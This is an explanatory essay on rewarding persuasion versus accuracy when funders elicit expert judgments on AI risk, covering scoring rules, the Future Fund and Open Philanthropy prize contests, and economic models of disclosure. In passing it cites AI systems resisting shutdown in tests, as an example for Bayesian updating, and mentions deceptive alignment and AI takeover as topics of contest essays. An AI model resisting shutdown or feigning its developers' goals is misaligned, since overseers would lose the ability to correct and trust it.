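# Rewarding persuasion versus rewarding accuracy when eliciting expert judgments on AI risk

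## Why expert judgments on AI risk are hard to pay for

Belief elicitation means getting people to state what they believe, usually under a payment rule meant to pay the most for careful, honest answers. It works most easily on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how well a product will sell next quarter. Funders and researchers who worry about artificial intelligence want to use it on questions whose answers may not be known for decades. Two prize contests have used roughly this question: if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job a person can, exists by 2070, will humanity go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it lost control of that AI?

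A funder has to act on some answer now. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead put the question to the public on behalf of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for changing its mind. Beckstead's own answer was 15%. Beckstead thought it quite possible that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should put even more into it, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning which of these was true would have changed where hundreds of millions of dollars went.

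Experts can advise such a funder, but the funder will have to wait decades to check their advice against the facts. In the meantime, it can base payment on something it can observe sooner. Proposals differ on whether to reward arguments that change someone's mind, forecasts that prove accurate, or answers that match or predict those of other experts.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Beckstead explains it as fair betting odds. Someone with a credence of 15% would be about equally willing to buy or sell a 15-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true. A credence doesn't have to be based on a statistical model, and Beckstead's was not.

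The judge is the person or panel whose credence contestants try to change and who decides whether to award a prize. Judges' starting credences can differ widely. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) ran its own contest on nearly the same question, its panelists' credences ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

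odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 15% chance that humanity will lose control of AI, which is odds of 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. Researchers then report that advanced AI systems resist being shut down in tests. The judge thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if humanity is going to lose control and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 6 to 17 and the judge's credence rises to 6/23, or about 26%. A later finding with a likelihood ratio of one half would bring it back to 15%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's credence.

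Judges who agree completely about the evidence in a report can still change their estimates by different amounts, because they start from different probabilities. If two panelists both accept a likelihood ratio of 2, one who starts at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) goes to about 9.5%, a rise of less than five percentage points, while one who starts at 50% goes to about 67%, a rise of almost seventeen.

Evidence is also less useful if it is very unlikely to appear. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, illustrate this with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the odds of extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea might have a probability of 1% to 10%, but would barely change the odds of extinction. The most useful forecasting questions are about events between these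 two extremes.

### Answers that come late or never

A question resolves when its answer becomes known and its forecasts can be scored, but this can fail in several ways. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording did not cover them, when one of the question's assumptions failed, or when the question was conditional and its condition never came about. It does not score forecasts on ambiguous or annulled questions.

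Under those rules, if 2070 arrives without AGI, forecasters on the opening question will have waited more than forty years and will never be scored. If AGI does arrive, "no" never quite becomes final because the question sets no deadline for the catastrophe. Humanity could be safe in 2071 and lose control in 2100. If the answer is "yes" because humanity has gone extinct, no forecasters will be left to pay.

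*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) groups long-range forecasts and global catastrophes with more ordinary cases, such as a patient's report of side effects in a drug trial. In all of these cases, the person asking cannot promptly check the report against the truth. Funders can ask questions that resolve sooner, but Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about AI's progress next year will have a clear answer, but people can argue indefinitely about its relevance to 2070.

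Humanity can permanently lose control of its future to AGI only once, so even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of who had judged the risk well. If no catastrophe happened, that would be compatible with a credence of 5% or of 35%. It takes outcomes on many questions to tell a forecaster whose 70% is sound from one whose 60% is too low.

### Disputed terms

The opening question also depends on terms that people interpret differently, such as AGI. The Future Fund had in mind computer programs that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, but also counted any AI that would transform the world just as profoundly. Open Philanthropy meant AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost, and called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely".

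The lack of an agreed definition of AGI became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The science journalist George Musser reported that month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn far better than today's systems do, from far less text. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether the question's condition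 has already been met.

"Drastically curtail its future potential" is even vaguer. Suppose that in 2090 people live long and comfortable lives under AI systems that nobody can overrule. Some would call that the catastrophe in question, and others a success. Metaculus advises against asking when the United States will collapse and prefers questions about the country's 2050 score in a named report on freedom, but nobody publishes a comparable index of humanity's future potential.

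### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of disaster may also prompt people to prevent it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to few infections and a forecast of 20% leads to many, so whatever probability the forecaster publishes is wrong.

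The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast for a world with distancing and another for a world without it, since both can be correct. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still generally fail to elicit correct forecasts, partly because the forecasts help determine which policy officials choose, and only the forecast for that policy can be scored. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, likewise found that when a prediction can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. In their simulations of a toy case, the error was often larger than 5 to 10%.

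The opening question is conditional on AGI existing, but not on what governments and AI companies do about it. If enough of them believed a forecast of 40%, they might take precautions that lower the risk below 40%.

### Effort, honesty and disclosure

A payment rule is incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by reporting what they truly believe. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an investor who wants an analyst's probability that a project will succeed. The investor pays

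100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

where r is the probability the analyst reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The squared gap is known as the Brier score. An analyst whose credence is 0.75, and who reports 0.75, receives 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25. A bolder report of 0.9 would pay 99 or 19, which averages 79. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain. The honest report has the highest average, and the same holds for any other credence the analyst might have. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule.

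The result assumes that the analyst cares only about the average. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75 and report 0.5. People may also misread their incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed experimental tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers.

Incentive compatibility has a stronger and a weaker form. If the payment depends on the real outcome, as it does for the analyst, honesty can be the best policy whatever anyone else reports. Lehmann explains that if the payment depends on other people's reports, a rule can at most offer an equilibrium, in which honesty is best for each person provided that the others are honest too.

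Honest reporting is one of three things the funder may want to buy, and the analyst's case shows that an expert can report honestly without putting in effort. Suppose the analyst begins at 0.5, and research would shift that credence to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. Without research, the honest report of 0.5 earns 75. With research, the average payment is 81.25, so the research is worth 6.25 to the analyst. If the analyst values the time and trouble it takes at more than that, the investor gets an honest but uninformed answer.

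If the investor instead pays 100 when the outcome that the analyst called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 50 on average and a researched answer earns 75. The research is then worth 25, four times as much as before. Liu and Saona show that, for yes-or-no questions with capped payments, the strongest incentive to do the research comes from a rule that treats all reports on the same side of the starting credence alike. But under this rule, an analyst whose credence is 0.75 earns just as much by reporting 0.51 or 0.99, and so has no reason to report 0.75 exactly. A flat fee gives experts no reason to lie but, as Lehmann points out, it also gives them no reason to work.

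The third thing is disclosure of the expert's reasons for the answer. A funder deciding between research projects can do little with "15%" alone. Karger and colleagues add that forecasters can reach a right answer from a bad theory or a wrong answer from a good one, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

Paying for accuracy can discourage forecasters from sharing information when they compete. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, observe that sharing useful information in a contest on comparative accuracy helps rivals, so contestants gain by withholding it and can even gain by misleading others. They suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, came with blank comments. Even without a comment, a forecast of 100% from someone with a strong record suggests that they know something.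 Sempere and Lawsen did not consider deliberate misinformation an urgent problem in 2021, when such contests were small. Metaculus sometimes awards prizes for comments as well as for accuracy.

An essay prize has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Entrants must give their reasons to have any chance of winning, but the payment does not depend on whether they believe those reasons.

### The rival rules

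Several kinds of rule could be used to reward expert judgments on AI risk. A persuasion payment rewards an argument for how far it moves a judge's credence, whatever turns out to be true. Proper scoring rules reward forecasts for how close they are to the outcome. Peer prediction needs no outcome and scores a person's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. The Bayesian truth serum, a related method, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

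Karger and colleagues advocate reciprocal scoring for existential risks. Under this method, each group of forecasters earns its reward by predicting the median forecast of a separate group. It relies on forecasters of proven skill, many of them superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Karger and colleagues also propose paying for arguments according to how much they improve readers' forecasts.

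| Rule | What it pays for | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion payment | A change in the judge's credence | A judge who reports changes of mind faithfully, and whom true arguments tend to move more than false ones |
| Proper scoring rule | Closeness of a forecast to the outcome | A question that resolves while the payment still matters; forecasters who care about the average payment and cannot sway the outcome |
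| Peer prediction and truth serums | A statistical relation between one person's report and other people's | Several people with related information who expect one another to be honest; in many versions, shared starting beliefs; in the original truth serum, a large group |
| Reciprocal scoring | Accurate prediction of another skilled group's median forecast | Groups that cannot collude, each expecting the other to study the question and aim at the truth |
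| Paying arguments for the accuracy they produce | Improvement in readers' forecasts | Readers who forecast both before and after reading, on questions that resolve |

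## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI risk

Two philanthropic funders have offered prizes for changing their minds about AI risk. In September 2022 the Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for a single piece of analysis. Open Philanthropy offered a total of $225,000 in March 2023 and was the only one of the two to pay out.

### The case for paying for a changed mind

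The Future Fund's interest in AI depended on a few hard judgment calls. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, argued that outsiders had not examined those calls closely enough. Hundreds of millions of dollars depended on them, so $1.5 million in prize money was cheap by comparison. The fund would also get its answer before it had spent the money, and would get the reasoning as well as a number.

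The fund hoped to hear from people who had stayed out of the debate. Some critics held that speculation about advanced AI was foolish and that experts could easily explain why if they took the trouble. A very large prize would test whether such experts existed.

Fund staff would judge the entries by their effect on the staff's own probabilities. Beckstead and colleagues expected to learn the most by focusing on these probabilities, though they did not ask anyone else to treat them as authoritative. An essay that convinced an outside panel but not the staff would have changed no grants. The fund reserved the largest prizes for large changes of mind, which would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its work.

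### The Future Fund's terms

The starting credences were Beckstead's own. The fund promised $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of them to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for a much bigger change in the credence for either of the first two propositions.

| Proposition | Starting credence | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it lost control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
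| AGI will be developed by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will be developed by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | None |

Entrants could also win without moving a credence that far. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have qualified as a reference if it had been new. The fund also offered smaller prizes of $50,000 and $15,000 for the entries it found most useful.

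The fund's staff did not plan to read every entry. They expected a big winner to publish an argument, attract favourable attention, reach the fund through people it trusted, and change minds in conversation. The commenter Finngoeslong pointed out that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had drawn almost no attention online. Open Philanthropy found them because it had committed to reading every entry.

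As a check on the staff, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc would choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the more prominent entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded it one, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, with at most one such payment per proposition. The Future Fund acknowledged that superforecasters had a proven record only on shorter-term events, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

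### Objections from entrants

The announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Beckstead asked readers there to predict why the contest might fail.

Many answered that they did not know the judge's cruxes, the underlying beliefs that the conclusion depended on. Habryka had begun an essay arguing that the risk was high, but could not tell whether it addressed Beckstead's biggest uncertainties. The two had probably read most of the same arguments, so their disagreement probably came from some other belief that Habryka couldn't identify. Beckstead replied by pointing to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into premises and gives each a probability. Beckstead found Carlsmith's figures reasonable, if perhaps a little low overall, and said that an entrant could argue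 for different figures or propose a better set of premises.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, doubted that this was enough. Beckstead's views drew on reports published by Open Philanthropy, which had already paid outside experts to review some of them. By nostalgebraist's reading, all three reviews of a report on when AGI might arrive were strongly negative, as were two of the three that academic economists wrote on the final version of a report on explosive economic growth. One of those economists, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of such growth at about zero. Yet Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came away from the exercise more convinced than before. A potential entrant could see that expert criticism had failed to move these funders, but could not tell why it had failed.

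Tom Davidson, who wrote both reports, replied that he had published a response to every review and that the reviewers were kinder than the quotations suggested. One reviewer had called his work the most serious attempt to estimate AGI's arrival that they had seen. But nostalgebraist had also raised a selection problem that Davidson's reply did not address. The people who disagree most with a funder, the ones this fund most wanted to hear from, are the least likely to enter because they have the most to explain and the lowest chance of success.

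Another complaint was that the prizes rewarded disagreement more than confirmation. The fund had conceded in a footnote that its rules might encourage people to hold views unlike its own. It said this was hard to avoid because it wanted information that would change its decisions, and added that people who agreed with it could still win the $200,000 reference prize. Pablo objected that confirmation can change decisions too. If an essay shows a funder that its 15% credence is well founded, that credence becomes less likely to shift later, and a funder that expects its views to hold has reason to give away more of its money now.

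Beckstead called this reasonable but kept the rule. A prize for resilience would be hard to explain simply, and Beckstead thought the fund would make its views more robust mainly by considering the best arguments for quite different views. That works only if people submit those arguments, and Yonatan Cale worried that entrants would instead attack positions the fund did not hold, and that the fund would then take its unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right.

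Jay Bailey warned that the money could distort entrants' own beliefs. Someone who starts at 20% and sees a half-million-dollar prize at 35% has a motive to find 35% plausible. Bailey suggested that entrants work out their own answers before looking at the fund's, and listed the three questions without the fund's numbers so that they could. This would help a conscientious entrant, but the judges could not tell who had done it. NunoSempere added that an entrant with evidence on both sides would do best to present only the side that pushed towards a threshold, and proposed paying for each bit of information instead.

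Another weakness was the wording of the propositions, which TruePath said allowed arguments that were technically valid but nearly useless. Suppose a devastating nuclear war before 2070 is fairly likely. If AGI exists by then, armed forces will probably use it to gather intelligence or run weapons, so it will play some part in causing the war even if the war would have happened anyway. An entrant could use this to raise the first probability without showing whether AGI makes catastrophe more likely. TruePath suggested comparing the chance of extinction given AGI with the overall chance of extinction, and promised to include such arguments in any entry unless the fund fixed the wording.

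The fund had reserved the right to clarify any rule that produced "wacky unintended results", and Beckstead settled some borderline cases, though entrants had to ask about each one. It would count as a catastrophe under the first proposition if AGI locked humanity into a future that was wonderful by today's standards but had less than 1% of its potential value. It would not count if AGI faithfully served someone whose values ignored animal suffering, though Beckstead said this would be "a really big deal".

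The fund said its judges might resist admitting a mistake. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would call that spending misguided, so the fund set up the superforecaster panel. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted the fund to go further and put someone less worried about AI on the main judging panel, perhaps one of the superforecasters. Guy Raveh doubted that anyone could reliably forecast well in fields where they had no expertise. The superforecaster panel could award a consolation prize but could not make the fund change its grants, and it would see only entries that had already attracted upvotes or nominations. Raveh pointed out that the forums where people cast those votes leaned towards the fund's views.

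Some valuable arguments could not win a large prize. MichaelDickens pointed out that an essay could show that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the AI problem, a possibility Beckstead had raised, without changing any of the three probabilities. The same was true of an essay showing that AI risk was much cheaper or much harder to reduce than the fund supposed. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that it seemed best to start with something the fund could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

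The fund also refused to reward analysis that it considered dangerous to publish. Grant Fleming thought this rule conflicted with one of the better arguments that AGI will arrive late, which is that today's methods lack some essential component that researchers are ignoring. An entrant would have to name the component to make the case properly, and the judges might then disqualify the entry for helping people build AGI.

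Competition can discourage forecasters from sharing information, and Geoffrey Miller expected a similar problem with these prizes. Forum users normally help improve one another's drafts, but with so much money at stake, a rival might withhold useful comments, vote an essay down or criticize it unusually harshly.

Most of these problems came from the particular rules and could be fixed fairly simply, for example by explaining Beckstead's reasoning at greater length or tightening the definitions. Judges' reluctance is harder to remove, because nobody else can verify whether an entry has changed their minds.

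The fund never applied its rules, because in November 2022, about six weeks before the deadline, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes, and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accepted essays first published on or after September 23, 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize. It kept close versions of the fund's first two questions and left out the one about 2100.

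It dropped the thresholds. An essay could win by changing a panelist's central estimate or the shape of the panelist's probability distribution around it. It could also win by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, even if nobody's estimate moved. This partly met Pablo's objection, since a clear essay that agreed with the panel now had some chance of winning.

However, entrants knew less about the panelists' cruxes than before. Open Philanthropy kept the panelists' names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay to one person's beliefs. It disclosed only that they came from both its global health and its longtermist teams, that its published work on AI broadly represented their views, and that their credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The same essay might therefore have to persuade people at both ends of that range.

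Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges first screened every essay, without knowing who wrote it, to exclude entries not made in good faith, including AI-generated text. Up to four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. In the last two rounds, judges separately scored each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs (67% of the total) and how far it clarified the underlying concepts (33%).

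With these weights, a clearer essay could beat a more persuasive one. An essay that scored 4 for changing beliefs and 10 for clarity would total 5.98, while one that scored 6 and 5 would total 5.67. The contest therefore rewarded persuasion only in part, and winning a prize did not prove that any judge had changed their mind.

All the judges were Open Philanthropy employees or contractors. Jason Schukraft explained in the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the organisation had considered outside judges, partly because its own staff might miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different worldview and an unfamiliar style of argument. It decided against outside judges because it wanted entries to update its own thinking, and they would find it harder to represent its point of view. It was also testing that thinking in a separate project,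 in which staff worked directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

### What the winners changed

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and announced six winners in September 2023. As Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported, two essays won $50,000 each:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
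- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that leaves human control behind.

Two more entries won $37,500 each. David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events. The $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and to Alex Bates, who examined how uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the overall risk.

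Chris Leong asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the list of winners suggested that it had become less worried. Schukraft answered that staff held a range of opinions and that, even among the judges, the entries had not collectively moved "our views a ton". The winners leaned sceptical because the judges, who were more worried about AI than most, had been looking for the best challenges to their own worldview. ShayBenMoshe then asked whether and how any submission had changed a panelist's mind, but got no answer in the thread.

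Schukraft's explanation makes it hard to treat the list of winners as evidence about AI risk. A panel that thought the risk negligible and wanted its view challenged might have given prizes to six alarming essays. The small change in the judges' views is also hard to interpret. The judges may have started with sound credences that good arguments should not have changed much, the entries may have been weak, or the judges may have been as reluctant to revise their views as the Future Fund's critics feared. Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' credences before and after reading, which would at least have shown whose views changed and in which direction.

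The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and they found some arguments in the winning essays much more convincing than others. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. Outside the contest, the Forecasting Research Institute received a $75,000 award for the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

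Well-informed readers disagreed about whether the winning arguments were sound. According to the interest-rate essay, people who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. Rates were not high, so either the markets were wrong or transformative AI was not close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal before the contest ended and still stood by it. Ted Sanders, another entrant, replied that the judgment of investors with a lot of money at stake is at least some evidence. Matthew Barnett thought the prospect of AI might lead people to invest more, which could push rates down.

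Bates's essay attracted a more technical dispute. Bates combined forecasters' answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. If one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has the better record in forecasting complex events. But Sevilla thought Bates had made a more basic error by treating forecasters' answers about each step as independent, since someone pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next.

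The contest gave nobody a particular reason to find such errors. Mowshowitz did not think to enter the rebuttal, and regretted not doing so after the original won. Readers could see that the panel valued an essay, but Mowshowitz complained that they could not tell which points the judges had found useful, which had only sharpened a disagreement and which they had mostly rejected.

Neither funder tied any part of a prize to whether AGI arrives by 2043 or to what happens afterwards, so a mistaken argument that convinced the judges could have earned as much as a sound one. Open Philanthropy's offer of $225,000 drew 135 entries, several of them detailed enough for experts to find specific faults, but we can't tell from the contest whether the judges ended up closer to the truth.

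### Smaller bounties and bets

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically within a few years, and offered to pay critics. The group's *About Us* page lists payments of $100 for finding an error, $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and at least $250 for changing the group's mind on an important forecast enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. The last payment rewards persuasion and has the same basic design as the Future Fund's prizes, but is a tiny fraction of their size.

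The group also invited critics to bet against it, so the payout depends on what happens. The AI Futures Project's post on reactions to *AI 2027* describes the first two confirmed bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right as of April 2028 and pays $800 if he is wrong, so he would break even on average if his chance of being right were 8/9, or about 89%. The judges will be the top three AI systems at the time and some or all of three named people, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

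## When paying for changed minds leads to true beliefs

Someone who is paid only for changing a judge's mind can still leave that judge with accurate beliefs under certain conditions. Since about 1980, economists have worked out many of these conditions by studying salesmen, lobbyists and prosecutors, whose audiences know the speaker has a stake in the answer.

### Paying for every change of mind

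In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace proposed a way to get the truth from an untrusted informant. Suppose a judge wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the informant has plenty of evidence about it. The judge can check that each piece of evidence is genuine, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggested paying the informant a fee every time the judge switches answers within a fixed period.

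An informant who wants money has no reason to stop while the remaining evidence would change the judge's answer, because showing it would earn another fee. The judge should therefore finish with the answer that all the evidence supports, even if the judge never sees all of it. The informant doesn't need to share or even understand the judge's values, so the scheme also works for questions about what someone ought to do.

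The final answer can only be as good as the informant's evidence, so misleading evidence will mislead the judge. The fee must also outweigh the cost of producing the evidence and any stake the informant has in the answer. An employee of an AI company might give up a fee to protect the value of their shares.

The judge must also respond to evidence and admit when it changes their mind. A judge could listen to everything, privately switch answers, and keep the fee by not saying so. Grace proposes giving the judge a stake in the declared answer, such as a bet on it or a commitment to act on it when the period ends. A bet on whether humanity will lose control of AI would take decades to settle, but a funder could commit to basing its next round of grants on whichever answer it last declared.

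The scheme also lets the informant profit from the order of the evidence. This is easiest to see in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), where independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Log-odds of zero mean a credence of 50%. Suppose the judge starts at −0.5, a credence of 38%, and answers "no". The informant has three items that each raise the log-odds by 1 and two that each lower them by 1.

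| Order of the items | Log-odds after each item | Paid changes |
|---|---|---|
| +, −, +, −, + | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 5 |
| +, +, +, −, − | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| −, −, +, +, + | −1.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The judge sees the same evidence and finishes at 62% in every case, but pays five times as much if the informant alternates. If the informant has three more items worth +1, showing them after the alternating sequence would earn nothing, because the judge already answers "yes". If the informant therefore withholds them, the judge stays at 62% when the full evidence supports 97%. Grace's scheme gets the judge to the right answer but not necessarily to the right credence, which a funder needs when deciding how much to spend.

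The alternating sequence works only on a judge who takes each item at face value. A judge who noticed the pattern could predict the next reversal, and anyone who expects to shift their belief in a known direction should already have done so.

Paying for every change of answer, including changes back, is essential. Suppose the informant has one item worth +1 and two worth −1, so the full evidence would take the judge from 38% down to 18%. Under Grace's rule, the informant shows the favourable item and collects a fee, then shows an unfavourable one and collects another, leaving the judge at "no". If the judge paid only for a different answer at the end, the informant would show the favourable item and stop, with the judge at "yes".

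The Future Fund's large prizes were closer to this second arrangement. The fund would award each prize at most once, and an entrant who moved the fund's credence from 35% back to 15% would not have crossed any prize threshold.

### Sceptical judges and rival advocates

A judge can sometimes get all the evidence from an informant who wants only one answer. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about a product or be vague about them, for example by saying that it "meets or exceeds" a standard, but cannot say anything false. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives assumes that anything missing is bad news, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters.

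The same thing would happen with an expert who wants a funder's credence to be as high as possible. Suppose the expert's evidence, once shown, would put the credence at 3%, 9%, 15% or 33%, with equal chances, so the funder starts at the average of 15%. An expert with evidence for 33% will show it. Silence then means 3%, 9% or 15%, which average 9%, so an expert with evidence for 15% does better by showing it too. That lowers the average for silence to 6%, so an expert with evidence for 9% also shows it. Only an expert with evidence for 3% has nothing to gain by showing it, and the funder can infer 3% from the silence.

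This depends on the funder knowing that the expert has evidence. Suppose half of all experts have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Experts will then often be silent simply because they have nothing to report, and in equilibrium the funder's estimate after silence is 12%. Experts whose evidence supports 3% or 9% do better by keeping quiet, so the funder never sees their evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed a buyer who could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which the readers of a prize essay cannot do.

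Even a very suspicious judge may not have time to consider every fact. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented, and so isn't fooled, but learns less than the salesman knows.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list other obstacles from earlier research, including the cost of disclosure and naive listeners. They studied people who never gain from revealing everything. For example, if a shopper proves exactly how much a product is worth to them, a monopolist can charge that price. They show that equilibrium in such cases can involve anything from full disclosure to none. A consultant whose work depends on a funder remaining uncertain might be in a similar position.

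Fixed prizes can also reward entrants whose evidence is too weak to justify payment. This follows from the analysis of yes-or-no decisions in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). Suppose a funder pays when its credence reaches 35%, and some entrants say only that their evidence supports at least 20%. Half of them have evidence for 20% and half have evidence for 60%. The funder can't tell them apart, so it moves to the average, 40%, and pays them all. Entrants with the stronger evidence could prove it, but they would earn the same prize, so they have no reason to expose the weaker ones. The Future Fund's larger prize for going above 75% would help only if some entrants could move the funder that far.

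Competition between advocates can make up for a judge's lack of suspicion. Suppose two advocates know all the facts, and one wants to raise the judge's credence while the other wants to lower it. If the credence is higher than the facts support, the advocate who wants it lower gains by revealing all the facts, and if it is too low, the other advocate does. Grace's fee gives a single informant both of these motives in turn.

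Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985) that a judge who knows what facts to ask about and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed judge, but it can reduce how much knowledge and sophistication the judge needs when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

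These advocates already have their evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) also let advocates choose what to investigate. Each advocate can add to what the others reveal but not remove any of it, so more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. It can still change which facts come out, and sometimes leaves the judge worse off. When two advocates want exactly opposite things, they generally reveal everything. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) proved that, for questions with two possible answers, this happens in every equilibrium if the advocates have any real stake in what the judge believes and can run independent investigations.

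The Future Fund's rules set up only part of this contest. An entrant arguing for 7% had a reason to rebut one arguing for 35%, but neither had a reason to produce evidence that 15% was right.

### Claims that nobody can check

All of these results depend on evidence that the judge can verify. Economists call statements that are free to make and that nobody can check "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that an informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can convey only a broad category through cheap talk, such as "low" or "high". The listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

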